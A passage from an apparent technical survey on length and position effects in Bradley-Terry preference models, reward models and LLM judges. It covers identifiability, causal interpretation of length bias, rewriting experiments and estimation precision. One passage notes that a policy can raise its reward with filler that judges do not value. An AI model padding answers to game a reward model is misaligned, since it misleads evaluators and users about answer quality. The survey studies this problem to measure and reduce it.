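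*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives a sufficient condition for sports data. With a small penalty that keeps the estimates finite, the home effect has a unique fit if, for every division of the teams into two groups, a team from each group has hosted a team from the other at least once. The alphabetical design fails this condition because a is never second, but δ is still identifiable there because b and c also meet each other.

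The order effect becomes unidentifiable if one group of items always comes first and the other always second. Suppose an evaluator compares ten new language models with one reference model and always shows the reference answer second. Every log-odds then has the form λ_new − λ_ref + δ. Adding δ to all ten new scores and setting the order effect to zero leaves every log-odds unchanged, so position is a static covariate in this design. The ten models can still be ranked against each other, because their scores all shift by the same amount, but the evaluator can't tell from these data whether any of them is better than the reference model.

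### Why reward models are a harder case

A reward model scores single answers, most of which appear in only one comparison. If every answer had its own free score, a single vote would be the only evidence about the two scores in each pair, and the difference between them could account for any order or length effect. The reward model avoids this by computing every score with the same function of the prompt and the answer.

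This restriction is enough to identify a common order effect if annotators could have seen any given pair in either order. Position is not part of the text, so no function of the text can reproduce it.

Length, unlike position, can be computed from the text. Write q(y) for the quality of answer y, ℓ for its length and g(ℓ) for the effect of length on judgments, leaving out the prompt and assuming random order. The log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are

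q(y₁) − q(y₂) + g(ℓ₁) − g(ℓ₂).

For any function h of length, replacing q(y) with q(y) + h(ℓ) and g(ℓ) with g(ℓ) − h(ℓ) leaves each answer's total at q(y) + g(ℓ), so the probabilities for every possible pair of answers are unchanged. Setting h equal to g counts the whole length effect as quality, while other choices of h count quality as a length effect. Even an infinite number of votes would determine only the sum q + g, up to the usual shift, and not how to divide it between quality and length.

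The same problem arises whenever someone adds a neural network to an interpretable formula. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, defines such a formula as identifiable only if no quantity can move between it and the network without changing the loss. *findr* (2026), which predicts credit risk, makes the point for a logistic model, where the split between the linear part and the network is ambiguous without further constraints if the same covariates enter both.

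If g is linear, g(ℓ) = vℓ, the only ambiguity left is the value of v, but the data still don't determine it at all. In the example below, annotators have effectively revealed the total reward of four answers to one prompt. The last three columns divide each total between quality and length, using three different values of v per hundred words.

| Answer | Words | Total reward | Quality if v = 0 | Quality if v = 0.1 | Quality if v = 0.4 |
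|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 300 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| D | 400 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

All three divisions predict that people prefer D to A 77% of the time. If v is 0 or 0.1, D is clearly the best answer. If v is 0.4, D is no better than A and wins only because it is longer.

If two answers have the same length, h(ℓ) adds the same amount to both, so their difference in quality is identifiable whatever h is. A reward model can therefore learn which of two 200-word answers is better without anyone deciding how much length is worth. The identification problem remains for answers of different lengths, which are the comparisons that matter when a policy starts writing longer answers.

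Training will still produce some division between quality and the nuisance effect, but that division may depend on the network as much as on the votes. *BA-DPO* (2026) learns a length term while training a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. On MultiPref, a set of preferences from real annotators, the term settles at 0.77 to 0.81 for a policy with half a billion parameters and at 0.69 to 0.71 for one with 8 billion. A simpler estimate that counts every win of the longer answer as bias gives 0.99. Perhaps the larger network explains more of the longer answers' success by their content, but it might also be absorbing more of the bias, and the estimates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

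To choose one division, an analyst has to add an assumption about quality or collect a different kind of data.

### Forcing quality to be uncorrelated with length

The most common assumption is that quality and length are uncorrelated. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) uses the classical form of this assumption. It gives every item a free score and static covariates, and requires the free scores to sum to zero and have zero correlation with each covariate. These constraints make the model identifiable, and the free score becomes a residual, the part of an item's strength that the covariates can't explain. This is unobjectionable as a description, but reading the residual as quality adds the substantive claim that quality is uncorrelated with the covariates.

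In the example of the four answers, the straight line that best fits total reward against length rises by 0.4 per hundred words. Subtracting it produces the last column of the table, with A and D tied at 0.1. If the true length bias is only 0.1 per hundred words, as in the second-to-last column, then quality itself rises by 0.3 per hundred words on average, and the method counts this 0.3 as bias along with the true 0.1. D loses its entire true lead of 0.9 over A because the method attributes to length all the variation that quality shares with it.

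Rügamer's method first trains the network without any constraint, then finds the part of its output that is linear in the chosen features and moves that part into the formula. This makes the formula's coefficients well defined but leaves the sum of the formula and the network's output, and hence every prediction, unchanged. Preference accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether the linear part belonged in the formula.

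*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the assumption to trained policies' answers. It standardises reward and length for each prompt, fits a line to one policy's answers, and subtracts the length contribution. The paper says that improvements in the adjusted reward reflect "qualitative gains rather than verbosity". This claim holds if good answers in the evaluation are no longer than bad ones. If a policy improves by adding explanations that its answers needed, the adjustment will remove some of the improvement.

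Using a curve instead of a line makes the assumption stronger. In the last column of the table, the middle lengths still score worst, and a flexible enough curve would remove that pattern too. With four answers of four different lengths, nothing would be left. In a larger dataset, a flexible curve removes the average difference between lengths and leaves only differences among answers of similar length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that one such method, which smooths reward against length after training, assumes that the true reward is independent of length.

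The assumption that human preferences have no true correlation with length may be false. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own method. Readers usually rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and users sometimes ask for a long answer.

A quality score's correlation with length also depends on which answers are used to measure it. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports results by Park and colleagues for policies trained directly on preference pairs. The reward implied by such a policy was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data, but substantially correlated with it on the policy's own answers. A quality score made uncorrelated with length in one collection of answers may therefore favour longer answers in another.

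### Limiting the form of quality

Restricting the form of quality can also rule out h. If quality is a weighted sum of only correctness and relevance grades, the usual rank condition applies, and the length coefficient is identifiable as long as no weighted sum of the grades reproduces length. Springall's model restricts quality in this way, with covariates and no free scores.

This approach assumes that any feature missing from the list is unrelated to length. If completeness matters to readers but isn't graded, and complete answers tend to be longer, the length coefficient will include part of the value of completeness. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the full text as input removes this problem but brings h back, because the network can also represent length.

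*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) takes a middle course by allowing each item a free score but assuming that most of these are zero. Imagine five items with lengths of 100 to 500 words and total scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3. A length effect of 0.1 per hundred words explains the first four, and the fifth needs a free score of 0.8. Any other slope would require at least three nonzero free scores, so the sparsity assumption leads to 0.1. Forcing the free scores to be uncorrelated with length would instead give a slope of 0.26, because the item with the unusually high score is also the longest.

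Sparsity seems reasonable if most items follow a simple rule and a few deviate from it. It is less plausible for answers to a prompt, since it would mean that most of them differ only in the measured covariates.

### Changing length while holding content fixed

New data can help if they include answers with the same content but different lengths. Suppose a writer shortens answer y to y′ without changing its quality. Then q(y) = q(y′), so the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are g(ℓ) − g(ℓ′), which is the length effect alone.

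In the four-answer example, suppose a writer cuts D from 400 words to 100 and annotators compare the two versions. The long version should win 50% of the time if v is 0, 57% if v is 0.1, and 77% if v is 0.4. The original data could not distinguish these three divisions, but a few hundred votes on the new comparison would probably rule out at least one of them.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why ordinary data rarely let an analyst separate the effect of one attribute of a text from the effects of the rest. Their example is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. To isolate the effect of politeness, an analyst needs polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But the text determines how polite an email is, so politeness can't vary once the analyst holds the whole text fixed.

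Existing data can be enough to separate quality from a nuisance effect under causal assumptions, one of which is that the nuisance attribute still varies when the other relevant content is fixed. For length, the data would have to contain both long and short answers with the same relevant content. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses a similar idea and keeps only the words that affect both the attribute and the outcome. It distinguishes cases where irrelevant words only make the variation seem absent from cases where it really is absent. Selecting words can't help if every thorough answer in a dataset is long, because there are no short, thorough answers to compare.

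Rewriting supplies these pairs, but it still requires an assumption. The argument with h applies to rewritten pairs too, because they are still pairs of texts. Assuming that the two versions are equally good rules out h. If q(y) = q(y′), adding h(ℓ) to one and h(ℓ′) to the other makes them unequal unless h(ℓ) = h(ℓ′).

That claim can easily be wrong. Suppose v is 0.1, but cutting D to 100 words removes an explanation worth 0.2. The long version then leads by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the analyst estimates v at 0.17. Now suppose a writer pads A from 100 words to 400, and the filler makes it 0.2 worse. The long version then leads by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the estimate is 0.03. Because damage from cutting raises the estimate and damage from padding lowers it, the true v lies between the two estimates if neither kind of rewrite improves an answer.

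## Is a preference for longer answers a bias or a sign of quality?

Leaderboard data can usually identify the length coefficient v, but v only measures how much better longer answers do in the votes. They may do better because length impresses the judges or because the longer answers really are better, and v can be the same in both cases.

*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, defines length bias at a given length as the average gap between the predicted score and the true quality of translations of that length. To measure it, the researchers built groups of translations with the same true quality. Votes on ordinary answers come with no separate measure of quality, so we can't interpret v as a bias without explaining why longer answers win.

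### Three explanations for the same votes

Length and quality may have a common cause, called a confounder. A language model handles some topics better than others, and its answers on those topics may be both more accurate and longer. Judges who care only about accuracy will then tend to choose the longer answers.

Length may instead be a mediator, meaning that quality affects length, which in turn affects the judgment. A good answer about applying for a visa lists all the documents the applicant needs, which takes more words than listing half of them. Or length may affect the judge directly, for example because a long answer looks like it took more effort.

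Suppose language model M's answers average 300 words and model N's average 200. M wins 60% of the time, a lead of 0.4 in log-odds, and the fitted v is 0.4 per hundred words. Adjusting for length subtracts 0.4 from M's lead and leaves a tie. For each explanation, the table shows M's real lead in quality and how often M would win if someone trimmed its answers to 200 words or padded N's to 300 with filler.

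| Why longer answers win | M's lead in quality | M wins, M trimmed | M wins, N padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good topics make answers both accurate and long | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| The extra words carry useful points | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| Judges like length itself | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The adjusted tie matches the quality lead only in the last row. When accuracy is the common cause, the remedy is to measure it and add it to the model, which would reduce v to zero. Adjusting for length instead subtracts accuracy, because length is standing in for it. When the extra words carry useful points, the adjustment estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of using M instead of N with length held fixed. This estimate excludes the value of M's additional points because M needed more words to make them.

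The explanations can also both be true. If 0.3 of the 0.4 comes from useful points and 0.1 from a liking for length, the raw votes overstate M's quality lead by 0.1, and the adjusted score understates it by 0.3. If N's answers are also clearer, and this adds 0.2 to N's quality, M leads by 0.2 in the votes and by 0.1 in quality, but the adjusted score puts N ahead by 0.2, a reversal caused by over-adjustment.

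Something similar may happen in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The experiments measured accuracy against the annotators' choices, so some of the drop could come from removing bias, but probably not all of it.

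### What judges seem to reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) controls for some possible confounders by holding the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the position fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in length was then associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Topic and general differences between models can't easily explain this result, but it could still come from useful content or from a preference for length itself. The length effect was also larger for longer prompts and for controversial topics, so a single v would miss some of the variation.

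Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested the effect of length without added content. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a language model's answers with a baseline model's. When they repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times, it won less than half its comparisons with the ordinary GPT-4 answer. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers that GPT-4 wrote under an instruction to be comprehensive won more often. The judge model's preferences evidently didn't depend on length alone. But text repeated three times is easy to notice, and these tests don't rule out a bias toward well-written filler.

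A clear marking standard seems to help graders avoid rewarding length itself. In Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, language models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and graded the answers using a rubric and usually the official answer. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.60 to 0.74. But some models wrote up to 2.3 times as much as others with no effect on their scores, and Lin concludes that length was a proxy for completeness.

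Other results look more like bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the preferred answers to clinical questions tend to be longer, even when they are no better on the criteria that matter for safety. This isn't conclusive, because the preferred answers may have been better in other ways, such as clarity. But it does show that developers can't assume longer medical answers are safer.

### When votes support a causal conclusion

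*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which preference data can answer "what if" questions. The prompt x and two answers y and y′ together are the treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the vote is the outcome. Each person has a potential vote L(x; y, y′) on every pair, equal to 1 if that person would choose y. The data contain only the votes on pairs that people saw.

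Their first assumption is consistency: the vote someone casts on a pair is that person's potential vote on it. The next is that there is no unobserved confounding, so which pair people see is unrelated to how they would vote. The last is positivity, which requires every combination of prompt and answers to have some chance of appearing. Together these give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

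The left side is the average vote if everyone judged the pair, and the right side is the average among those who did judge it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of this average equal the difference between the two rewards.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because almost no possible answer will ever appear in a dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore reduce texts to a smaller set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and length. If these features capture everything that affects the votes, every combination of features only needs some chance of appearing, a condition they call latent positivity. An analyst can then predict votes on a new pair from votes on other pairs with the same features.

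Even latent positivity can be hard to satisfy. One of the paper's own examples is that complete answers are seldom succinct. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. A language model wrote its legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the longer document in a pair is the better one in 99.3% of cases. It is therefore hard to tell from lawyers' ordinary votes on these pairs whether the lawyers reward quality or length.

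Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm from such correlations with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers graded on several criteria. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and generated preference labels from it. They trained reward models on four sets of 15,000 pairs, giving the models only the texts and the labels. Across the sets, the correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

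| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, but the correlation lowers accuracy on them by almost 7 more points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, half of training pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only 14% do at 0.9, leaving the reward model few examples from which to learn which criterion matters more. The problem barely shows in ordinary test accuracy. More data would eventually solve it, because conflicting pairs still occur, but the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is already 0.63.

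### Users who write their own prompts

On many platforms the person who votes also wrote the prompt, which breaks the assumption of no unobserved confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. The votes on detailed answers then come mostly from people who prefer detail.

For example, suppose an extra hundred words raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.4 among experts and lowers them by 0.2 among everyone else, and the two groups are the same size. If only experts' prompts produce pairs that differ in length, the estimated length effect will be 0.4. If both groups judged those same pairs, the longer answer would win 52% of the time, which is an effect of about 0.1.

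A second case study tests this kind of confounding with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels that judge each set of prompts by the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the goal matched the type of prompt, from 50% of 30,000 training examples to 100%. They gave each reward model the applicable goal as input. A plain reward model's accuracy on mismatched examples fell from 60.0% to 54.9% as the share of matching training examples rose to 100%.

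They also trained a version with a separate output for each goal and a penalty on internal features that reveal the goal. When 90% of training examples matched, this version scored 58.9% on mismatched examples, against 55.9% for the plain model. When all of them matched, it scored only 53.5%. A better design can learn more from a few mismatched examples, but it needs some in the training data. Platforms face a harder problem because they usually don't know each user's goal.

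Even if all the assumptions hold, they identify only what people would choose, including any liking for length that the judges share.

### Making length vary on purpose

An experimenter can remove confounding by choosing at random whether to ask a model for a long or a short answer, so that neither the topic nor the user influences the choice. But longer answers usually contain more, so the experiment measures the effect of length and added content together.

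*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) bases its length adjustment on deliberate changes in verbosity. For each of two models, the researchers fit a line relating average score to average length across the verbosity conditions. They average the slopes, set the result to zero if it is negative, and use it to adjust scores to a reference length, which is 1,151 characters for standardised clinical scenarios. This adjustment too can remove credit for useful content.

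Deliberately varying answer length also helps satisfy the positivity assumption. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length adjustment doesn't check whether a model's answers vary enough in length, and suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers when they don't.

Another option is to match answers on length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each test answer with a baseline from its own band. Win rates from human judges and the judge model then differed by about one percentage point. On the original benchmark, people chose answers written for both detail and relevance 66.7% of the time, while the length-adjusted win rate for those answers was 49.4%. Hu and colleagues regard this as a failure of the adjustment. But the human votes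 may also have a length bias, and the adjusted score is meant to predict the win rate between answers of equal length, so the gap alone doesn't show which number better reflects quality.

Researchers can also hold content fixed and vary length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems, testing whether reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, with a concise and a verbose version of each correct solution. An older reward model does better when the correct solution is verbose, while some newer ones do worse, which suggests that attempts to remove length bias have overcorrected.

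### Rewriting twice

Rewriting an answer to a different length comes closest to changing length alone, but the rewriter usually changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4o rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the rewards of the two rewrites and ignores the original's, because spelling corrections and other tidying should affect both rewrites equally and cancel out.

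In one example, a short, untidy answer about solid-state drives gets a reward of 0.134. GPT-4o rewrites it to be longer, and the reward rises to 0.174. GPT-4o then shortens that rewrite, and the reward falls to 0.163. The difference between the original and the longer version suggests a length effect of 0.040, but the difference between the two rewrites is only about 0.010. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from changes that remained after the answer was shortened.

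Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A simple comparison of reviews and a comparison using one rewrite both showed a penalty for beginning with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more typos. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. When they applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than simple comparisons between long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons.

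The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add explanations and shortening it tends to remove them. A second rewrite therefore won't cancel their value. The estimates are probably best read as the effect of making an answer longer the way GPT-4o does. They also describe reward models, not people, and Reber and colleagues note that it is unclear how this sensitivity carries over to a policy trained on the reward.

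### Training on altered answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains a reward model on altered answers. Crome prompts a language model to identify the attributes that determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute while trying to leave the others unchanged. The reward model learns from pairs of original and altered answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

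Crome also takes existing pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. For a tie with reward difference d, the loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when d is zero and rises to 1.13 when d is 2. A detailed answer about visas and a thin one are equally useless to someone asking about bread, so the reward model learns not to favour the detailed one merely because it is longer. This avoids having to assume that a rewrite has preserved quality. The assumption is now that both answers are worthless for the new question, which is much easier to accept.

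On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Crome raised the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry reward model from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier method that also adds training pairs reached 83.5%, though it beat Crome on the difficult chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly outperformed its rivals on 21 of 23 types of change that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrasing. These are good results for general robustness, but they don't isolate the effect of length.

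Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that irrelevant attributes are not consequences of the relevant ones. Length violates this assumption whenever completeness makes an answer longer. The unrelated questions help, but they only train the reward model not to reward length when the content is irrelevant. How to treat the extra words in a relevant answer remains an open question.

### What a length-adjusted score means

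An evaluator can have good reason to adjust for length even without knowing why longer answers win. Suppose judges value only useful points, and longer answers contain more of them. A reward model may still learn to use length as a shortcut, and a policy can then raise its reward with filler that no judge would value. Subtracting the length effect takes some deserved credit from complete answers, but a developer may reasonably accept that because it also reduces the incentive to pad.

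Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call length an "undesirable mediator" and ask how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The question is useful, but a length adjustment answers it correctly only if no confounder remains. In the example of M and N, the adjusted score is a tie. Trimming M's answers would produce a tie if the extra words carry useful points or if judges like length itself. But if M's answers are longer only because it writes more on topics it handles well, M would still win 60% of the time at equal length.

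The adjustment may not stop length from raising the score either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its instructions asked for. Some of that change may reflect real differences in quality, since changing the length limit can make an answer better or worse.

A length-adjusted score therefore estimates how a model would do at equal length, but users will read its answers at the length it normally writes. If M's extra hundred words name two more documents that a visa applicant needs, M is the better choice for that applicant, even though the adjusted score shows a tie.

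## How are the models fitted, and how precise are the estimates?

An evaluator who adjusts for length has to estimate the scores and the length coefficient from the same votes. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores and coefficients that make the observed votes most probable. Each comparison is a row of the same logistic regression as in the plain model, with added columns for order and length. If A's answer comes first and is 150 words longer than B's, these columns hold +1 and 1.5, and the log-odds for A are λ_A − λ_B + δ + 1.5v. Ordinary regression software can fit this model if the analyst leaves out the intercept and fixes one score at zero.

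Ties add a third outcome, so the regression becomes multinomial. Davidson's model suits this form because the logarithms of its three weights are linear in the scores, the order shift and log ν.

At the maximum of the likelihood, the fitted model reproduces certain totals in the data. In the plain model, as Butler and Whelan explain, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With an order term, the expected number of wins by the first-shown item also equals the actual number, and with a tie parameter, so does the expected number of ties. Yan's equation for a covariate implies that, when the covariate is length, the winners' expected total advantage in length equals their total advantage in the votes.

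### When estimates become infinite

If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. For example, a lead of 5 gives a win probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Software usually stops at a large, meaningless estimate.

Ford showed in 1957 that the plain model's estimates are finite and unique if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. Every item can have won and lost without meeting this condition. In an example from Butler and Whelan, a and b beat each other once, c and d beat each other once, and a beats c once. Neither c nor d has beaten a or b, so the fitted probability that b beats d is 1, though they never met.

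Nuisance terms make the problem worse. Butler and Whelan take the same five games and suppose that the home team won all of them except a's win at c. The model gives a and b an even chance against each other if it has no home term. Adding one lets the model fit every result perfectly, with a large home advantage and a still larger gap between a and c, and all five fitted probabilities become 1. The same can happen with a length term. In general, estimates are infinite if some choice of scores and coefficients never makes the loser of a comparison the favourite and makes the winner the favourite in at least one.

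In typical reward-model data, each answer has either won or lost its only comparison, so fitting a separate score to each answer would make every score infinite.

The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. As Fang and colleagues note, this guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the results. It is equivalent to taking the most probable scores under a normal prior. Suppose A beats B ten times out of ten. If the prior for A's lead has mean zero and standard deviation 1, the estimated lead is 1.63 and A's win probability is 84%. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimates are 2.65 and 93%. The estimates depend heavily on the prior because ten wins rule out a large disadvantage for A but provide little information about how large its lead is.

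Butler and Whelan prefer to report which pairs have a fitted probability that is 0, 1 or undetermined. Their algorithm finds these pairs, then estimates the other probabilities in the usual way. To rank teams, they average each team's win probabilities against all opponents, counting undetermined probabilities as one half. In the five-game example without a home term, teams a and b each average 0.833, and c and d each average 0.167.

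### Fitting one group of parameters at a time

With many items, it is often easier to alternate between fitting the scores and fitting the other parameters. Suppose A wins 67 of 100 comparisons when shown first and 57 of 100 when shown second. With δ = 0, matching A's 124 wins out of 200 gives a quality gap of 0.490. With that gap fixed, matching the first-shown answer's 67 + 43 = 110 wins gives δ = 0.213. Refitting the scores with this δ changes the gap to 0.495, and further rounds barely change either number.

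For the scores, Ford's own method repeats a simple update. It divides an item's wins by the sum of 1/(πᵢ + πⱼ) over its comparisons, using the current strengths, and takes the result as the new πᵢ. Butler and Whelan describe an analogous method for ties. In Davidson's model, the new ν is the number of ties divided by the sum, over all comparisons, of

√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

When the regression table is too large for memory, Yan recommends the same approach for covariates, alternating between Ford's update for the scores and Newton's method for the coefficients. Because any local maximum of these models' log-likelihood is also a global maximum, alternation will reach the maximum if it exists, but it may be slow when the scores and a covariate can explain the same votes.

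### Correlation between length and the scores

Yan's analysis splits each covariate into a part that score differences can reproduce and a residual that they can't. The rank condition for identifiability requires only that some residual remain, but the precision of the estimated coefficient depends on how large that residual is.

Let R² be the share of the variation in length differences that the items' columns explain. The variance of the estimated length coefficient is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if length were unrelated to which models were competing. With R² = 0.9, the variance is ten times as large and the standard error 3.2 times as large.

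Take 10,000 votes between closely matched language models, with a typical length difference of 100 words. An even contest carries a quarter of a unit of information, so the standard error of v is about

1 / √(10,000 × ¼ × (1 − R²)).

The standard error of the estimate of v is 0.02 when R² = 0 and 0.063 when R² = 0.9. If the estimate is 0.1, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14 in the first case and from −0.02 to 0.22 in the second. The second case would need 100,000 votes to match the precision of the first. An R² of 0.9 means, roughly, that average answer length varies three times as much between models as one model's answer length varies from prompt to prompt.

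The uncertainty carries over to the adjusted scores. For two models whose average lengths differ by 200 words, an error of 0.063 in v changes the adjusted gap by 0.13, or about three percentage points of win rate. Alternation also converges more slowly, because near the maximum each round removes only a fraction 1 − R² of the remaining error. At R² = 0.9, reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes about 22 rounds.

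### Penalties move effects between length and quality

An analyst with dozens of possible covariates may want to use the data to choose among them. BTLLasso, software by Schauberger and Tutz, does this with a lasso penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values from the log-likelihood. Unlike a ridge penalty, it sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, determines the strength of the penalty.

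This makes sense when the aim is prediction, but the analyst includes a nuisance coefficient to remove its effect. If the penalty shrinks v, the unpenalized scores of models that write longer answers rise to account for the wins that v no longer explains. In the earlier example, models A and B average 300 and 200 words, and A leads by 0.3 at equal length. If the penalty halves v from 0.1 per hundred words to 0.05, A's reported lead rises to about 0.35. If it shrinks v to zero, the lead rises to about 0.4.

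The penalty also shrinks v more when length is correlated with the scores, because the scores can then account for much of the effect of length and a smaller v barely worsens the fit. A lasso penalty that lowers v from 0.1 to 0.095 at R² = 0 lowers it to 0.05 at R² = 0.9. It is safest not to penalize any covariate whose effect the analyst wants to remove.

Penalising the scores has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of four answers of 100 to 400 words, no number of votes could determine v. With even a tiny ridge penalty on the quality scores and none on v, the software will report v = 0.4, the value that minimises the sum of squared scores. This amounts to assuming that quality is uncorrelated with length, although the penalty was meant only to keep the estimates finite. Penalising v but not the scores gives v = 0. Penalising both equally gives 0.33 if length is measured in hundreds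 of words, but 0.4 per hundred words if it is measured in single words. A unique solution from penalised software is therefore not evidence that the data identified the parameters.

### Precision as the number of items grows

Classical theory assumes a fixed number of parameters, but each model added to a leaderboard adds a score to estimate. Yan analyzes the case where the number of items n grows and each pair is compared a fixed number of times. A score's error shrinks like 1/√n, because each item takes part in about n comparisons. A covariate coefficient's error shrinks like 1/n, because all of the roughly n²/2 comparisons help estimate it. In simulations with one comparison per pair, going from 100 to 200 items shortened the intervals for scores from 1.14 to 0.81 and those for covariate coefficients from 0.12 to 0.06.

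The same difference appears in the 1,230 games of the 2018–19 NBA season. Yan's estimate of the home effect has a standard error of 0.065, while those of the teams' scores are between 0.34 and 0.38.

Errors in the many estimated scores bias the covariate coefficients, and this bias is of the same order as the coefficients' standard errors. Yan's correction raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals slightly, from 94.0% to 95.1%, in one simulation with 100 items. Sparse data had a larger effect on coverage. When only a tenth of the pairs were compared, with 100 items and 30 covariates, the intervals for score differences contained the true value 87% to 89% of the time.

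### Leaving the noise distribution open

All of this assumes the logistic curve. Song and colleagues drop that assumption, but they need one continuous covariate with special properties. Its effect must have a known sign, and they fix its coefficient at 1. They then give each comparison between i and j a value Y, which is zero if the side favoured by this covariate wins. If the other side wins, Y is +1/f when the winner is i and −1/f when it is j, where f is the density of the covariate at its observed value. Only wins by the side that the covariate disfavours therefore contribute, and they count for more when the covariate's value is rare. The average of Y equals the score gap plus the effects of the other covariates, so least squares gives the estimates.

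The covariate must range widely enough to outweigh any combination of score gap, other covariates and noise. For text, length could meet this condition only if a sufficiently longer answer always won, whichever models wrote the two answers, and that seems unlikely.

In their simulations, Bradley-Terry estimates of one score were off by 0.17 on average when the noise was normal and by 0.21 when it was logistic with a smaller spread than the standard one. Estimates from their method were off by less than 0.02 in both cases. But they fixed the special covariate's coefficient at 1 in both fits. Changing the spread of logistic noise only rescales the parameters, so a Bradley-Terry fit that estimated this coefficient freely would have accounted for the 0.21 error. When the noise was standard logistic, the Bradley-Terry estimate was better, with a bias of 0.01 compared with −0.07 for their method.

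More flexible models also give less precise estimates. On the same NBA season, Yan reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹² for the home effect, while Song and colleagues report 0.027, though they also include recent form and tiring schedules. Their special covariate is the difference in recent winning percentage, and the reported win rate falls from 86% to 13% as this difference grows. One would expect it to rise, so this may be a coding error.

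### A neural network for the covariate effects

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logistic curve but lets the covariates have any smooth effect. Item i's total score is λᵢ + f(xᵢ), where a neural network represents f. For example, f could increase with length up to 300 words and decrease after that.

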